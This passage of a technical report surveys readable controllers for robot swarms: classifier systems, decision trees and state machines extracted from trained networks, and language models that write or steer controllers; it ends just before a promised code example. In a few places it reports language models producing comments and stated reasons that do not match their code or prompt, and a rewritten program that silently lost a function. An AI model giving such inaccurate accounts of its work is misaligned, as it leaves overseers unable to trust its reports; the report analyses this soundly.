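accuracy = 0.1 × (ε / ε₀)^−ν

With ε₀ at 10 and ν at 5, an error of 20 reduces accuracy to about 0.003. The 1### rule has an average error of 90, so its accuracy is practically zero. The system then moves each rule's fitness towards its share of the total accuracy among the rules that proposed the same action.

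Accuracy alone would not favor general rules, since a narrow rule can be just as accurate. XCS favors them because it takes parents from the rules that proposed the current action but deletes rules from the whole list, so a rule that applies more often has more chances to reproduce. If 101# and 1#1# are equally accurate, 1#1# gradually takes over because it matches twice as many situations. The even broader rule ##1# also turns an empty robot towards the nest, which is worth much less than turning a loaded one, so its prediction is often wrong and it loses fitness. Rules therefore become more general until roughly the point where another wildcard would cause errors.

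Lanzi points out that because XCS measures a rule's accuracy relative to other rules, a rule with no competitors in its situation gets a high fitness even if its predictions are inaccurate.

### Robots that learned their rules

Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti carried out the most widely cited robot experiments with classifier systems in the 1990s. These experiments either predated XCS or did not use it. Dorigo and Colombetti's system, Alecsys, ran several classifier systems side by side. Some learned a single behavior each, while others learned which behavior should control the robot. A person decided how to divide the task, and this division lets a reader at least find the part of the controller that handles a given behavior.

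*Alecsys and the AutonoMouse* (Dorigo, 1995) reports that a small real robot, the AutonoMouse, learned to approach a light under several conditions of noise and damage. It had binary sensors and two motors with four commands each, which gave it 16 possible actions. Dorigo and Colombetti compared rewarding the robot for reaching a goal with rewarding every step a training program judged correct. According to Studley, rewarding the goal worked better for simple light following. Judging every step also requires the programmer to know much of the solution in advance. *Robot shaping* (Colombetti, 1994) concludes that classifier systems are a practical way to develop autonomous robots.

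The AutonoMouse moved in steps of a fixed size. In *ZCS and TCS learning classifier system controllers on real robots*, Hurst, Bull and Melhuish instead let an obstacle-avoiding robot continue each action until an event occurred, such as a change in one of its binary sensors. This does not work with a continuous light sensor, because its reading changes all the time. Their Temporal Classifier System (TCS) therefore uses the rules themselves to define an event. Each rule's condition now contains a range for each sensor, and the system keeps checking whether the rules behind the current action still match. If they all match, the action continues, and if none do, it ends. If only some match, the system uses the rules' strengths to decide whether to continue.

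TCS also multiplies the final reward by e^(−σt), where t is the time taken to reach the goal. With σ at 0.1 and time in seconds, a reward of 1,000 falls to 549 if the robot takes six seconds and to 407 if it takes nine. In *TCS learning classifier system controller on a real robot*, Hurst, Bull and Melhuish (2002) tested the system on a simple light-seeking task and reported that it adapted well.

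Studley gave the same kind of robot a harder test. The robot was 30 cm wide, with three light sensors and three actions (forward, left and right), and it drove in a pen 2.7 meters square with lamps at one end. In the easier task, it had 30 seconds to reach a particular floor tile beside the lamps. The harder task had two tiles, and an internal "energy" reading determined which was correct. Studley compared TCS with X-TCS, which combines TCS's treatment of time with XCS.

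Both systems learned the one-tile task in runs of about three and a quarter hours. The ratio of failures to successes averaged 0.155 for X-TCS and 0.294 for TCS, a statistically significant difference. TCS often steered the robot along a winding path, while X-TCS seemed to turn it towards the goal and then drive. Both used rules of the same form and took a similar number of actions per trial.

With two tiles, TCS never became reliable, even in runs of 1,000 trials that took about 20 hours over four days. The robot tended to concentrate on one tile and then switch to the other. X-TCS approached 100 percent success in about three and a quarter hours, although one of its five runs learned much more slowly. Studley suspected that TCS might have worked with better settings, but searching for them as thoroughly as in simulation would have taken about 25 years of robot time. The comparison therefore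 shows a practical advantage for X-TCS, which succeeded with settings not tuned for it, but doesn't prove that payoff-based systems cannot do the task. Studley and Bull (2005) add that their extended XCS learned a simple task in hours, whereas evolutionary methods had needed a week for a similar one.

Studley allowed up to 600 rules for TCS in the one-tile task and up to 2,000 for both systems in the longer two-tile comparison. These limits include duplicates, and the thesis does not give how many different rules remained at the end of a run. Even so, the limits are far above the 4 to 11 rules in the best controllers from the slope experiment.

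### What a reader gets from the list

A single X-TCS rule is easy to read. Studley gives the form as "go ahead" if the left, forward and right light readings each fall within a certain range. Predicting the robot's next action from the list of rules is harder.

An XCS rule predicts an action's payoff, although it looks like an instruction. XCS tries to learn the payoff of every action in every situation, including bad actions. A rule for a bad action, such as "if 1#1#, turn left" with a predicted payoff of 150, can have very high fitness because its prediction is accurate, but the robot will hardly ever follow it. In our foraging robot's ordered rule set, by contrast, the first rule that applies always determines the action.

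To predict the next action correctly, the reader must find every matching rule and calculate the weighted averages. This takes a minute with four rules, but with hundreds of overlapping rules the reader needs a computer, much as with the 50-weight network. The weights also depend on settings that appear in no rule. The related system UCS weights each rule's vote by its fitness, which is the rule's accuracy raised to the power ν, as Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown explain in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*. A different ν can therefore change how much each rule counts without changing any rule's condition.

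In half of the X-TCS trials, the system explored by choosing actions at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted values. With the numbers above, the robot would have a 725 / (725 + 431), or 63 percent, chance of turning right. Because the system keeps learning, an old printout may no longer match the robot's behavior. An accident investigator would need a copy of the whole rule list, with its predictions and fitnesses, from the moment of the accident.

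The sensor readings can also be hard for people to interpret. Studley summarizes an experiment by Katagami and Yamada in which a person used a joystick to teach a robot that used a version of XCS. The robot learned better when the teacher watched video than when the teacher saw the 16 sensor bits that the rules used.

Even a reader who reads a rule correctly may overestimate what the robot has learned. Rules with fixed ranges cannot express "the forward sensor is brighter than the other two". A robot that has learned to find the lamp at noon may therefore have to learn again at dusk, when all the readings are lower. A reader who summarized its rules as "drive towards the light" would miss this. To address this limit, Studley suggests more complex conditions, such as small programs or neural networks. Hurst and Bull, in *A neural learning classifier system with self-adaptive constructivism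 for mobile robot control*, use a neural network for each rule, but the individual rules are then no longer readable.

### Shortening the list

Rule compaction means removing rules that seem unnecessary. XCS does some of this while it learns, through a process called subsumption. For example, if breeding produces the rule 101# and its experienced parent 1#1# already proposes the same action, the system discards the child and adds one to the parent's copy count. A stronger version finds the most general of all the rules that proposed the current action and merges into it the narrower ones it covers.

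Both versions save computing time but reduce the variety of rules available for further learning. Studley used only the milder version because the stronger one would also have removed overlapping rules that X-TCS needs. The system detects a change in the situation when some of the rules behind an action stop matching and others still match. These redundant rules make the list tedious to read, but the robot used them in deciding when to stop turning.

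A designer can also shorten the list after learning by deleting rules one at a time and checking against a log that the robot would still have chosen the same actions. This check covers only the situations in the log. Suppose the log comes from one foraging robot driving alone, so the last sensor bit is always 0. The designer deletes the rule ##11 because it never matches, but keeps a similar rule, ##10, because it is needed to keep the value of driving straight low when the lamp is on the right. The robot then behaves exactly as before, as long as the last bit stays 0.

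Then the designer puts 20 copies of the robot in the arena. When a loaded robot with the lamp on its right comes close to another, its sensors read 1011. The only rule for driving straight that still matches is 1###, with its unreliable prediction of 900. Its low fitness no longer matters, because there is no other prediction to average it with. The prediction for driving straight is now 900, against 725 for turning right, so the robot drives past the lamp whenever another robot is close.

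## Extracting a state machine or decision tree from a trained network

The methods so far search directly for a readable controller. A team can also train a neural network first and then copy its behavior into a readable form. The team can then train whatever kind of network works best, and it has a working controller to copy. Researchers often measure the copy's fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the network, as the share of decisions on which the two agree.

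The procedure depends on whether the network has memory. A recurrent network, which feeds some of its own values back into itself at the next step, usually yields a state machine. A network without memory usually yields a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the sensor readings that ends in an action. Unlike a behavior tree, a decision tree has no ticks or replies. The robot starts at the top at every time step and follows the answers down to one leaf.

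### Turning memory into states

Suppose that our foraging robot has no carrying flag, and that a single number h in its network serves as memory. Ten times a second, the network updates it:

new h = tanh(2h + 3 × black − 3 × white)

Here "black" is 1 on black floor and 0 elsewhere, "white" is 1 in the nest and 0 elsewhere, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The robot steers towards the light when h is positive and drives straight when it is negative.

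While the robot searches the gray floor, h stays at about −0.96. The first check on black floor raises it to 0.80 and the second to 1.00. Back on gray floor it settles at 0.96, until the white floor of the nest makes it negative again. Rounding to one decimal place leaves only six values: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and their negatives. (The 0.9 occurs when the robot clips the edge of a food patch and is on black floor for only one check.)

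Each of these six values is a state, but the three positive ones can be merged. The robot does the same thing at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and each floor color has the same effect on all three. White makes h negative, while black and gray keep it positive. These three values become one state, RETURN, and the three negative values become SEARCH. The result is the two-state machine from the start of the report, recovered from a formula that has no explicit states.

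Real networks have dozens of memory values and may take camera images as input. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, worked out a procedure for them:

1. Run the trained network many times, and record its memory and its internal summary of each observation.
2. Train two small networks to squeeze these records through a few units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the originals on the other side.
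3. Insert both into the original network, so that its memory and observations have to pass through these units. If the score drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the result, and list every memory pattern, observation pattern and transition that occurs.
5. Merge states that no sequence of observations can tell apart, and observations that always have the same effect.

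The researchers tested the procedure on three artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine, and it found that machine in 11 of 12 settings. They then applied it to networks that play Atari video games. A Pong machine shrank from 373 states to 3 and still won every point. In Breakout, the network scored 773, but the best machine scored 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine did not press it. Such moments were rare in the recordings, so the inserted units reproduced them badly.

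More recent methods differ in how they round and merge. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) works on a simple task with two input symbols and merges memory vectors once the network can no longer distinguish them. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds probabilistic state machines from recorded runs so that verification software can check them. One version uses an existing algorithm, Alergia.

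### Two opposite readings of Pong

In the three-state Pong machine, the current observation alone determines the next state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the network plays without using its memory.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found it hard to learn much from such small machines. Merging preserves what the machine does, but without regard to what its states mean, and a single state of a Pong machine covered screens that look quite different to a person. They therefore went back to the large machines and simplified only the diagram, for example by drawing a long, unbranched chain of states as one arrow. In one Pong machine, this left a single point where the screen affected what happened next. The choice there depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

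They then deleted, one at a time, the branches where a machine's next state depended on the screen, and replayed the game after each deletion. In all seven Atari games, they could delete every branch without lowering the score, which left a fixed sequence of moves that was the same whatever the screen showed. One Space Invaders machine scored 1,820 both with its 102 branches and without them.

The Pong machines support the conclusions that the game can be played without memory and that it can be played without observing the screen. Both are correct because the researchers used versions of the games that run identically every time. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task that involves chance, deleting branches removed only 11 of 195 decision points in one machine, and the score fell slightly. A swarm whose robots bounce off each other at random angles is probably more like Lunar Lander.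 Still, a condition in an extracted machine may not affect the score, and the only way to find out is to remove it and run the robots again.

### Copying a network's choices into a decision tree

For a network without memory, the obvious method is to record its inputs and outputs and fit a tree to them. This fails when the tree's mistakes lead to situations that are rare in the recordings. For example, a network that always steers loaded robots promptly towards the lamp produces few examples of loaded robots facing the wall. If the tree makes a loaded robot turn too far and face the wall, its next action is based on few examples and may be a worse mistake.

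An earlier method called DAGGER solves this by letting the tree drive and labeling each situation it meets with the action the network would have taken. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built their algorithm VIPER on this idea:

1. Let the network drive, record its choices and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree drive, and ask the network what it would have done in each situation.
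3. Add these answers to all the earlier ones, and draw a new training set in which important situations appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree and go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in test runs.

The importance of a situation is the expected future reward under the network's control minus the expected reward after the worst possible action. Suppose a searching robot on open floor has an expected reward of 500 points, or 480 after the worst move. For a loaded robot beside the nest, the figures are 900 and 300. The weights are then 20 and 600, so the second situation is 30 times as likely to enter the training set. Training therefore concentrates the tree's limited number of tests on situations where a mistake loses a lot of reward.

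This made the trees much smaller. To get a perfect score in Pong from the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still do not have the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that such trees are too deep for people to work through themselves. The objection is right, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can verify them.

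Their verification of a simplified Pong controller found a fault that testing had missed. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score over 50 test games, but the software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network handled this position correctly, so the extraction had introduced the fault. They could fix it by adding a node at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer, and with either change they proved that the tree never loses. They could not prove this for the network, which may have undiscovered faults of its own.

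### Trees for teams

Extracting trees for several robots is harder because each tree has to work alongside other trees. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first tried applying VIPER to one agent at a time while networks controlled the others, a version they call IVIPER. Each tree then learns to work with teammates controlled by networks, but trees replace those networks in the final team.

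The paper's main method, MAVIPER, collects data with all the trees controlling their agents together. It grows the trees in turn, one level at a time, and predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do in each recorded situation. It drops a situation from the training set if too few of the trees would choose correctly, because one agent's correct move may be of little use when its teammates choose wrongly.

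In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets, and an adversary was trying to reach only one of them. The IVIPER defenders both based their decisions mostly on the real target, while the MAVIPER defenders usually took one target each. Against a range of adversaries with trees of depth 4, the IVIPER defenders succeeded 33 percent of the time and the MAVIPER defenders 77 percent.

MAVIPER is slow, however. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduces HYDRAVIPER, which chooses the training data jointly instead of growing the trees jointly. It weights each situation by how much the team as a whole could lose there, then fits each tree separately. For three agents that had to spread out over three targets, HYDRAVIPER took about 206 seconds to produce the trees, compared with 21,189 for MAVIPER, and the results were almost the same. The trees had at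 most four levels of tests, few enough for a person to follow. They did worse than the networks on that task, but better at controlling seven sets of traffic lights in a simulation of Ingolstadt.

| Task | Network | Copy | Size of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (Koul and colleagues) | 21 | 21 | 3 states |
| Breakout (Koul and colleagues) | 773 | 423 | 8 states |
| Space Invaders (Koul and colleagues) | 1,820 | 1,430 | 6 states |
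| Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | 21 | 21 | 769 nodes |
| Simulated running robot (Bastani and colleagues) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes |
| Covering three targets, penalty (Chen and colleagues) | 122.7 | 144.5 | Depth 4 at most |
| Ingolstadt traffic, queue length (Chen and colleagues) | 23.0 | 19.8 | Depth 4 at most |

Lower numbers are better in the last two rows.

Of these studies, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) comes closest to a swarm. Up to seven simulated drones move on a 20 by 20 grid, look for three targets and send each other one of 128 learned signals. With five drones, the decision trees extracted from the networks agreed with them on 97.9 percent of decisions, but each tree had about 1,800 tests. Agreement was only 78.2 percent when the trees used raw sensor readings alone. The higher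 figure depended on quantities that the researchers had defined, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbors in radio range, so people supplied much of the vocabulary, as they do with modules and grammars.

All these teams are small, and each agent usually gets its own tree. A swarm of identical robots needs a single tree that works when every neighbor runs it too. Pooling the recordings from all the robots would be a natural way to train it, but the experiments above do not test that.

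### Extraction in robotics

Roboticists tried related ideas before VIPER. In *Reverse-engineering of artificially evolved controllers for swarms of robots*, Hauert, Zufferey and Floreano (2009) evolved neural networks for a swarm of small aircraft that had to form a radio link between people on the ground. Because evolved networks often do badly when the scenario changes even slightly, the researchers studied what the aircraft did and wrote simple controllers by hand that used the same strategy and were easier to adjust. They wanted to keep the strategy's efficiency without having to match the network's every decision. The method is hard to automate because it depends on people recognizing the strategy, but a person who can write such a controller has probably understood something about the swarm.

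Boolean networks make the conversion to a state machine more direct. Every node is 0 or 1, and a logical rule sets its next value from the values of a few other nodes, so the network already has a finite number of states and needs no rounding. Roli and colleagues, in *On the Design of Boolean Network Robots* (2011), trained such a network to drive a robot towards a light and then away from it after a clap. Garattoni and colleagues (2013) proposed training a Boolean network, recording the states it passes through, and summarizing them in a smaller state machine. A network with 20 nodes has about a million possible states, but a robot may visit only a few of them. The smaller machine covers only those states, and the robot may enter others in a new arena.

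A third approach leaves the network unchanged and studies how its numbers change over time, treating it as a dynamical system. In the one-number memory above, h moves towards either −0.96 or 0.96 on gray floor, with a tipping point at 0. These two resting values, or attractors, correspond to SEARCH and RETURN, and black or white floor pushes h across the tipping point. This analysis also covers details that a state machine leaves out, such as how long the push must last.

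In the classic example, Beer (2003) studied a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. Beer found that the agent tells them apart by moving back and forth beneath them, so the explanation has to include the agent's movements as well as its network. For one robot in a group of 20, the explanation would also have to include the movements of the other 19, and the plots that make a small network understandable are no longer possible.

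Other methods start from the swarm instead of its controllers. *How Swarms Differ* (2026), a paper on comparing collective behaviors, cites two such projects by Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert. The first (2022) evolves behavior trees until a simulated swarm resembles the one in a video, and the second (2025) tries to learn swarm rules only from changes in the environment. In the first, quite different trees produced similar swarms, so a tree that reproduces a swarm's behavior is weak evidence about the program its robots are running.

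### What 99 percent agreement leaves out

A controller that agrees with the original network on 99 percent of decisions can still differ from it often during a run. If 20 robots each make 10 decisions a second for 120 seconds, they make 24,000 decisions, and 240 of them differ from the network's. That is an average of 12 per robot, or one every half second across the swarm.

Most of these differences may be harmless, such as starting a turn a tenth of a second late, but any of them can change what neighboring robots encounter. A robot that turns left instead of right at the edge of the nest may block a loaded robot that would otherwise have got through, and both may then run into others they would have missed. From then on, the two swarms are in different situations, and the 99 percent figure no longer describes how similar their runs are.

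The differences may also be concentrated where they matter most. Suppose robots are close to one another for 5 percent of their decisions, or 1,200 in a run. If all 240 differences occur there, the copy agrees with the network only 80 percent of the time during encounters, and testing a robot alone would not reveal the problem. Farooq and Iqbal found a similar pattern in their drone experiments, where 68 percent of the differences occurred when a drone had at least three neighbors in radio range.

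They also give a worst-case limit. If a copy disagrees with the network on a share ε of decisions over H steps, the network's accident probability is at most the copy's plus H × ε. With 200 steps and 2.1 percent disagreement, the added term is 4.2, or 420 percent, which is too large for the limit to be informative. They therefore also ran the networks. The networks had a collision probability of 0.2 percent, compared with 0.3 percent in the model of the trees, and a 48.2 percent probability of finding all three targets, compared with 43.8 percent. The model contains other approximations, so the copying may not explain the whole gap.

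Even the collision result is less certain than they suggest. For seven drones, they add up the estimated risk for all 21 pairs and get 0.41 percent, below their limit of 1 percent. They state that the total would still be well below the limit with an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair. But across 21 pairs, that error would add 1.68 points and bring the total above 2 percent.

Agreement with the network can be a misleading measure for a single robot too. Bastani and colleagues construct an example that resembles a corridor. The network walks left and, just before the end, steps down through a hatch to collect the full reward. One copy also walks left but misses the hatch, so it gets no reward despite disagreeing with the network only once. Another copy walks right, disagreeing at almost every step, and gets nearly the full reward at the other end.

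A team that extracts a controller for a swarm should therefore make three comparisons.

The first measure is how often the copy chooses the same action as the network while the copy controls the whole swarm. The team should report it separately for robots that are alone, near another robot and in a crowd.

The second is agreement per trajectory. The team starts both swarms from the same positions and compares the robots' paths, or simpler quantities such as the time spent on each floor color and the number of encounters. Two runs of the same network will also diverge if the random turns differ, so the difference between network and copy is only meaningful when compared with the difference between two runs of the network.

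The third comparison is of the swarm's score over many runs, including the worst ones and runs with more or fewer robots. Milani and colleagues measured performance both with one tree among networks and with a whole team of trees. Swarm researchers could do the same by testing one robot running the copy alongside 19 running the network, and then 20 robots all running the copy. The score cannot replace the other two comparisons, because robots can move very differently and still score about the same, as they did in the foraging experiments.

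### Which controller to deploy

If the team deploys the copy, the program that people read is the one that runs. Milani and colleagues intend their trees to be deployed, and measure how well the trees perform instead of how closely they match the networks. The copy may even perform better than the network. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a decision tree received 23.3 percent more reward than the network it came from and kept the simulated grid running longer, although in one scenario it briefly overloaded a line. But the copy is a new controller and can have new faults, as the Pong paddle shows. The team cannot rely on the network's test results and has to test the copy itself, including on physical robots.

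If the team deploys the network, the extracted copy is only a hypothesis about how the network behaves. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses trees in this way, as a basis for explaining what an agent does. The copy can be accurate enough for a general description, such as "loaded robots head for the lamp". It is least reliable for unusual events, which are rare in the recordings and are often the ones that need explaining. After an accident, an investigator should run both the network and the tree on the logged sensor readings. If they disagree at the critical moment, the tree does not explain what the robot did.

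A team that wants a readable controller should normally deploy the copy if it is small enough to read and a swarm running it scores about as well as one running the network. If the copy scores much worse, deploying the network is defensible, but the safety case should then rest on tests of the network. A tree that contains 1,800 tests is hard to read, so readability is a weak reason to accept a loss in performance, though the tree may still be worth having if software can verify it.

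## Having a language model write the controller

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write a robot controller from an instruction in plain English. It was trained on huge amounts of text and code, so it can produce a first version in minutes without an objective function. The code usually has descriptive names and comments, which evolved trees lack, but the model writes these too, and they may not match what the code does.

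Researchers use language models for robot controllers in three ways. The model can write the whole controller, propose changes to controllers during an evolutionary search, or make decisions while the robots are working. The first two ways produce a fixed text that a person can read. In the third, a person can read only part of the controller, because the rest is a very large neural network.

### From an instruction to a controller

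The usual procedure has six steps, though few systems include them all:

1. A person describes the task in plain language.
2. Software adds a description of the robots and a list of permitted actions.
3. The model writes a program, state machine or behavior tree.
4. A parser or compiler checks the text and returns any errors to the model.
5. The controller runs on a simulated swarm.
6. A person or another model watches the result and asks for corrections.

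In an early example, *LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024), GPT-4o wrote a controller that gathers simulated robots in the middle of an arena and disperses them after 150 time steps. The simulator reported syntax errors to the model, while a person watched the robots and described any unwanted behavior. The user could then ask the model to look for security problems, such as code that sabotages other robots. The demonstration did not measure a success rate.

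*CommandSwarm* has more automatic checks. Besides parsing each behavior tree, it translates the spoken or typed command into English and rejects unsafe requests before the model starts writing. Its developers, Majeed and Majid, compared eleven small open models and gave one, Falcon3-10B, extra training on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees. They tested the original and retrained versions on 50 new commands. When the prompt contained no examples, the parser accepted none of the original model's trees and 72 percent of the retrained model's. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised those rates to 94 percent and 98 percent, so the examples helped more than the training.

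Majeed and Majid also measured how closely the wording of each tree matched a reference tree. This is a weak test of behavior, because replacing one selector with a sequence barely changes the wording but can reverse what the robot does. They acknowledge that neither measure shows whether a tree does what the user asked, and leave scoring the swarm's success in simulation to future work.

### Valid trees that fail

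*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) measured the gap between valid and correct trees in an experiment with single robots. A coding agent, which is a language model that can operate software tools, wrote the trees. Before writing a tree, the agent requests a "contract" from the robot's software. The contract lists the robot's skills, their parameters and the permitted types of node, and it can include templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn. The software checks the finished tree against the contract, and the agent can try again up to five times.

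The researchers tested two models on 110 simulated household tasks:

| Model | Templates | Valid at the first attempt | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 108 | 101 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 110 | 106 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | No | 97 | 55 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | Yes | 99 | 91 |

Without templates, the smaller model, Gemma, usually wrote valid trees but completed only half the tasks. In 37 of its 55 failures, the tree broke down while running, and in 13 it ran to the end without achieving the goal. Gemma failed all 12 tasks in which the robot had to search two places for an object and put it somewhere else. Templates raised its success rate on these tasks to 58 percent, so part of the improvement came from human knowledge of how to structure a tree.

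The team also requested ten tasks that the robots had no skills for. Depending on the robot and model, the agents refused between five and seven of them. For some of the others, they wrote valid trees for a similar task. For example, when asked to call an elevator, an agent combined driving with waiting. The contract permits both skills, so the check accepts the tree.

Both models also did well on 14 tasks with a real wheeled robot, where a person judged the results. The templates made little difference on these tasks. One tree made the robot spin continuously instead of panning back and forth as instructed, which the researchers counted as a partial success.

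### Testing a whole group

*GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generated Python programs for groups of robots and measured what the groups achieved. The system first turns the instruction into a list of constraints, such as keeping a minimum distance from other robots. The model then names and describes all the functions it plans to use before writing the code inside them. It reviews each function against the relevant constraints, and ordinary software checks the code for errors. After a run in simulation, a second model that can interpret video looks for problems and suggests corrections.

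The researchers tested GenSwarm in 100 trials on each of ten tasks, including flocking, exploration and surrounding a moving target. With the model o1-mini, 81 percent of trials succeeded. With GPT-4o on six of the tasks, 74 percent succeeded with video feedback and 71 percent without it. With 600 trials each, this difference could be due to chance. Two other systems based on language models succeeded in 40 and 31 percent of trials, even though the researchers excluded programs from those systems that would not run. The researchers did not compare GenSwarm with evolved controllers, and o1-mini and GPT-4o are now far behind the best models available.

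GenSwarm also sent programs to real robots automatically. Writing the code took about six minutes and installing it took about two. The robots had no onboard cameras, so a motion-capture system tracked them and sent each robot information about its surroundings.

The success criteria measure the swarm's outcome, but a program can meet some of them without doing the task well. Aggregation counts as successful if no robot is more than 1 meter from its nearest neighbor. Ten robots that form five pairs in different parts of the arena would pass, although most people would not call that gathering.

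Some GenSwarm programs make a swarm's behavior easier to predict than ordinary swarm controllers do, because they are partly centralized. For the task of surrounding a target, a function on a central computer gives each robot its own angle around the target. A reader can find the intended formation in that function without working out how it would emerge from the robots' interactions. However, the robots depend on the central computer for this step.

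### Code that changes during the mission

A language model can also rewrite the controller after the robots have started. *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich, 2025) describes a simulation in which 25 ground robots and 9 flying robots had to move forward in a square formation. Fifteen obstacles were in the way, and the robots had no code for avoiding them. When the swarm got stuck, the robot leading it at the time sent its sensor data to DeepSeek R1 with a general request for help. The leader then adopted the code it received and passed it to the others.

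The swarm completed the mission in 17 of 20 trials, and the method also worked in a demonstration with six real robots. In the three failed trials, the new code had lost the leader's mechanism for detecting when other robots were stuck, so the swarm left some behind. Someone who read only the new program would find plausible instructions for avoiding obstacles. They would notice the loss only if they knew what the old program did or compared the two versions.

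Like GenSwarm, this system avoids much of the problem of emergence. The robots organize themselves into a temporary hierarchy, so the model can write instructions for the formation as a whole. According to Zhu and colleagues, this is one reason it is easier to generate code for such a swarm than for one without leaders.

In *Auto-HSI*, Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues (2026) had a language model write state machines for controlling robots with hand gestures. The user demonstrates a gesture and describes what the robots should do in response. The model writes the states and the code inside them, and software compiles the code before accepting it. The model never commands the robots directly. In live tests, people used gestures to steer 50 simulated robots through a maze and to split them into two groups, and the researchers also operated real robots.

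The names in these state machines mainly help the model. Each machine has a label such as "movement", which the model uses to decide whether to extend that machine or create a new one when the user makes another request. The system instructs the model to avoid technical terms and not to ask users for feedback on the code. Users therefore learn what the robots do by trying the gestures, and may never read the controller. A misleading label could still lead the model to change the wrong machine.

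### Language models inside an evolutionary search

Genetic programming mutates programs at random. A language model can instead read a program and propose a change that looks useful, and the search keeps the change if it improves the score. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) credits Lehman and colleagues with showing that this works, but reports that language models seem to push programs towards particular structures. This might make the results look more familiar to a reader, but it reduces the variety that evolution needs.

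The method has already worked in mathematics and algorithm design. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) cites FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as examples, but states that using such searches to find behavioral rules for groups of agents is unexplored.

*When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) uses a language model to design robot bodies, and its approach to readability could carry over to controllers. The model edits the best bodies while ordinary mutation continues. After each round of simulations, it writes rules about what worked and what failed and records the designs that support them, so a reader can check each rule against evidence. When the researchers moved from small bodies to larger ones, searches that used these rules on average matched or beat a genetic algorithm on all seven tasks.

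An evolutionary search does not reward accurate names and comments, because the score depends only on what the robots do. Suppose a mutation changes a distance from 0.5 to 2 meters but leaves the comment "keep half a meter apart". Correcting the comment would not change the score, so selection does not remove the error. The model may then rely on the false comment when it proposes the next change.

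### Language models that decide during the mission

*LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) keeps a standard foraging state machine but replaces some of its decisions with calls to GPT-5-mini. Each simulated robot calls the model after delivering an item, after returning to the center empty-handed, and after searching without success for a minute. After a delivery, for example, the model chooses between returning to where the robot last found food, following a virtual trail, and searching at random. If the answer is late or not one of the options, the robot uses the standard rules. This happened in only 3 of 53,189 calls. The calls took 6.6 seconds on average.

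The researchers compared this with the same state machine without a language model, with seven settings tuned by a genetic algorithm. They varied the number of robots, the size of the arena and the arrangement of the food, giving 36 combinations. The robots with the language model collected more food in 33 of them, and 70 percent more on average. The advantage was largest when the food was in clusters (142 percent) and smallest when it was scattered at random (19 percent).

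This comparison with an evolved controller is useful but not very demanding. The genetic algorithm tuned the settings for only one of the 36 combinations, and it tested 300 candidates in 3,000 simulations, compared with 1.1 million in the kilobot experiment. The language model could also send a robot back to an earlier food site after a failed search, which the standard controller could not do. Still, the tuned controller collected less food even in the combination it was tuned for, so unfamiliar conditions cannot fully explain its worse performance.

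A reader can follow the state machine until it calls the model, but must then guess what the model will choose. The model also writes a reason for each choice, which software logs but the robot does not use. In one example from Li and colleagues, the model sends a robot back to a rich food site, giving as part of its reason that the robot "is set to use site fidelity", meaning that it should return to its last successful location. The printed prompt contains no such setting. The log therefore reliably records what the model chose, but is weaker evidence of why.

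A similar problem affects single robots. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to choose which parts of a behavior tree to activate in response to spoken-style requests, and reports an accuracy of about 94 percent. A person can see from the tree what the robot can do, but not how the model will interpret a given request.

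Sometimes the language model is itself the controller, and the only text to read is the prompt. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) tested whether twelve simulated particles, steered by either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, would form orderly lanes without communicating. In some runs, the prompt included an extra sentence offering them a die for random choices. When the particles started evenly spaced, those steered by Claude formed lanes with or without the die, but those steered by GPT formed lanes only with it. Without the die, about three of the twelve GPT particles were blocked in an average round. The experiment had few runs, but it suggests that a reader would need to know the model as well as the prompt to predict the behavior. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) similarly notes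 that code often reveals how a group of agents is structured, but that language models' responses within that structure have to be measured.

### A function called "spread out"

People can test ready-made modules like those of Maple and Chocolate in advance, but a language model that writes free-form code can invent new functions for every task. In GenSwarm, the names and descriptions even come before the code, so they record what the model intended each function to do. The following constructed example has a sensible name and comment, but the code does not always do what they promise:

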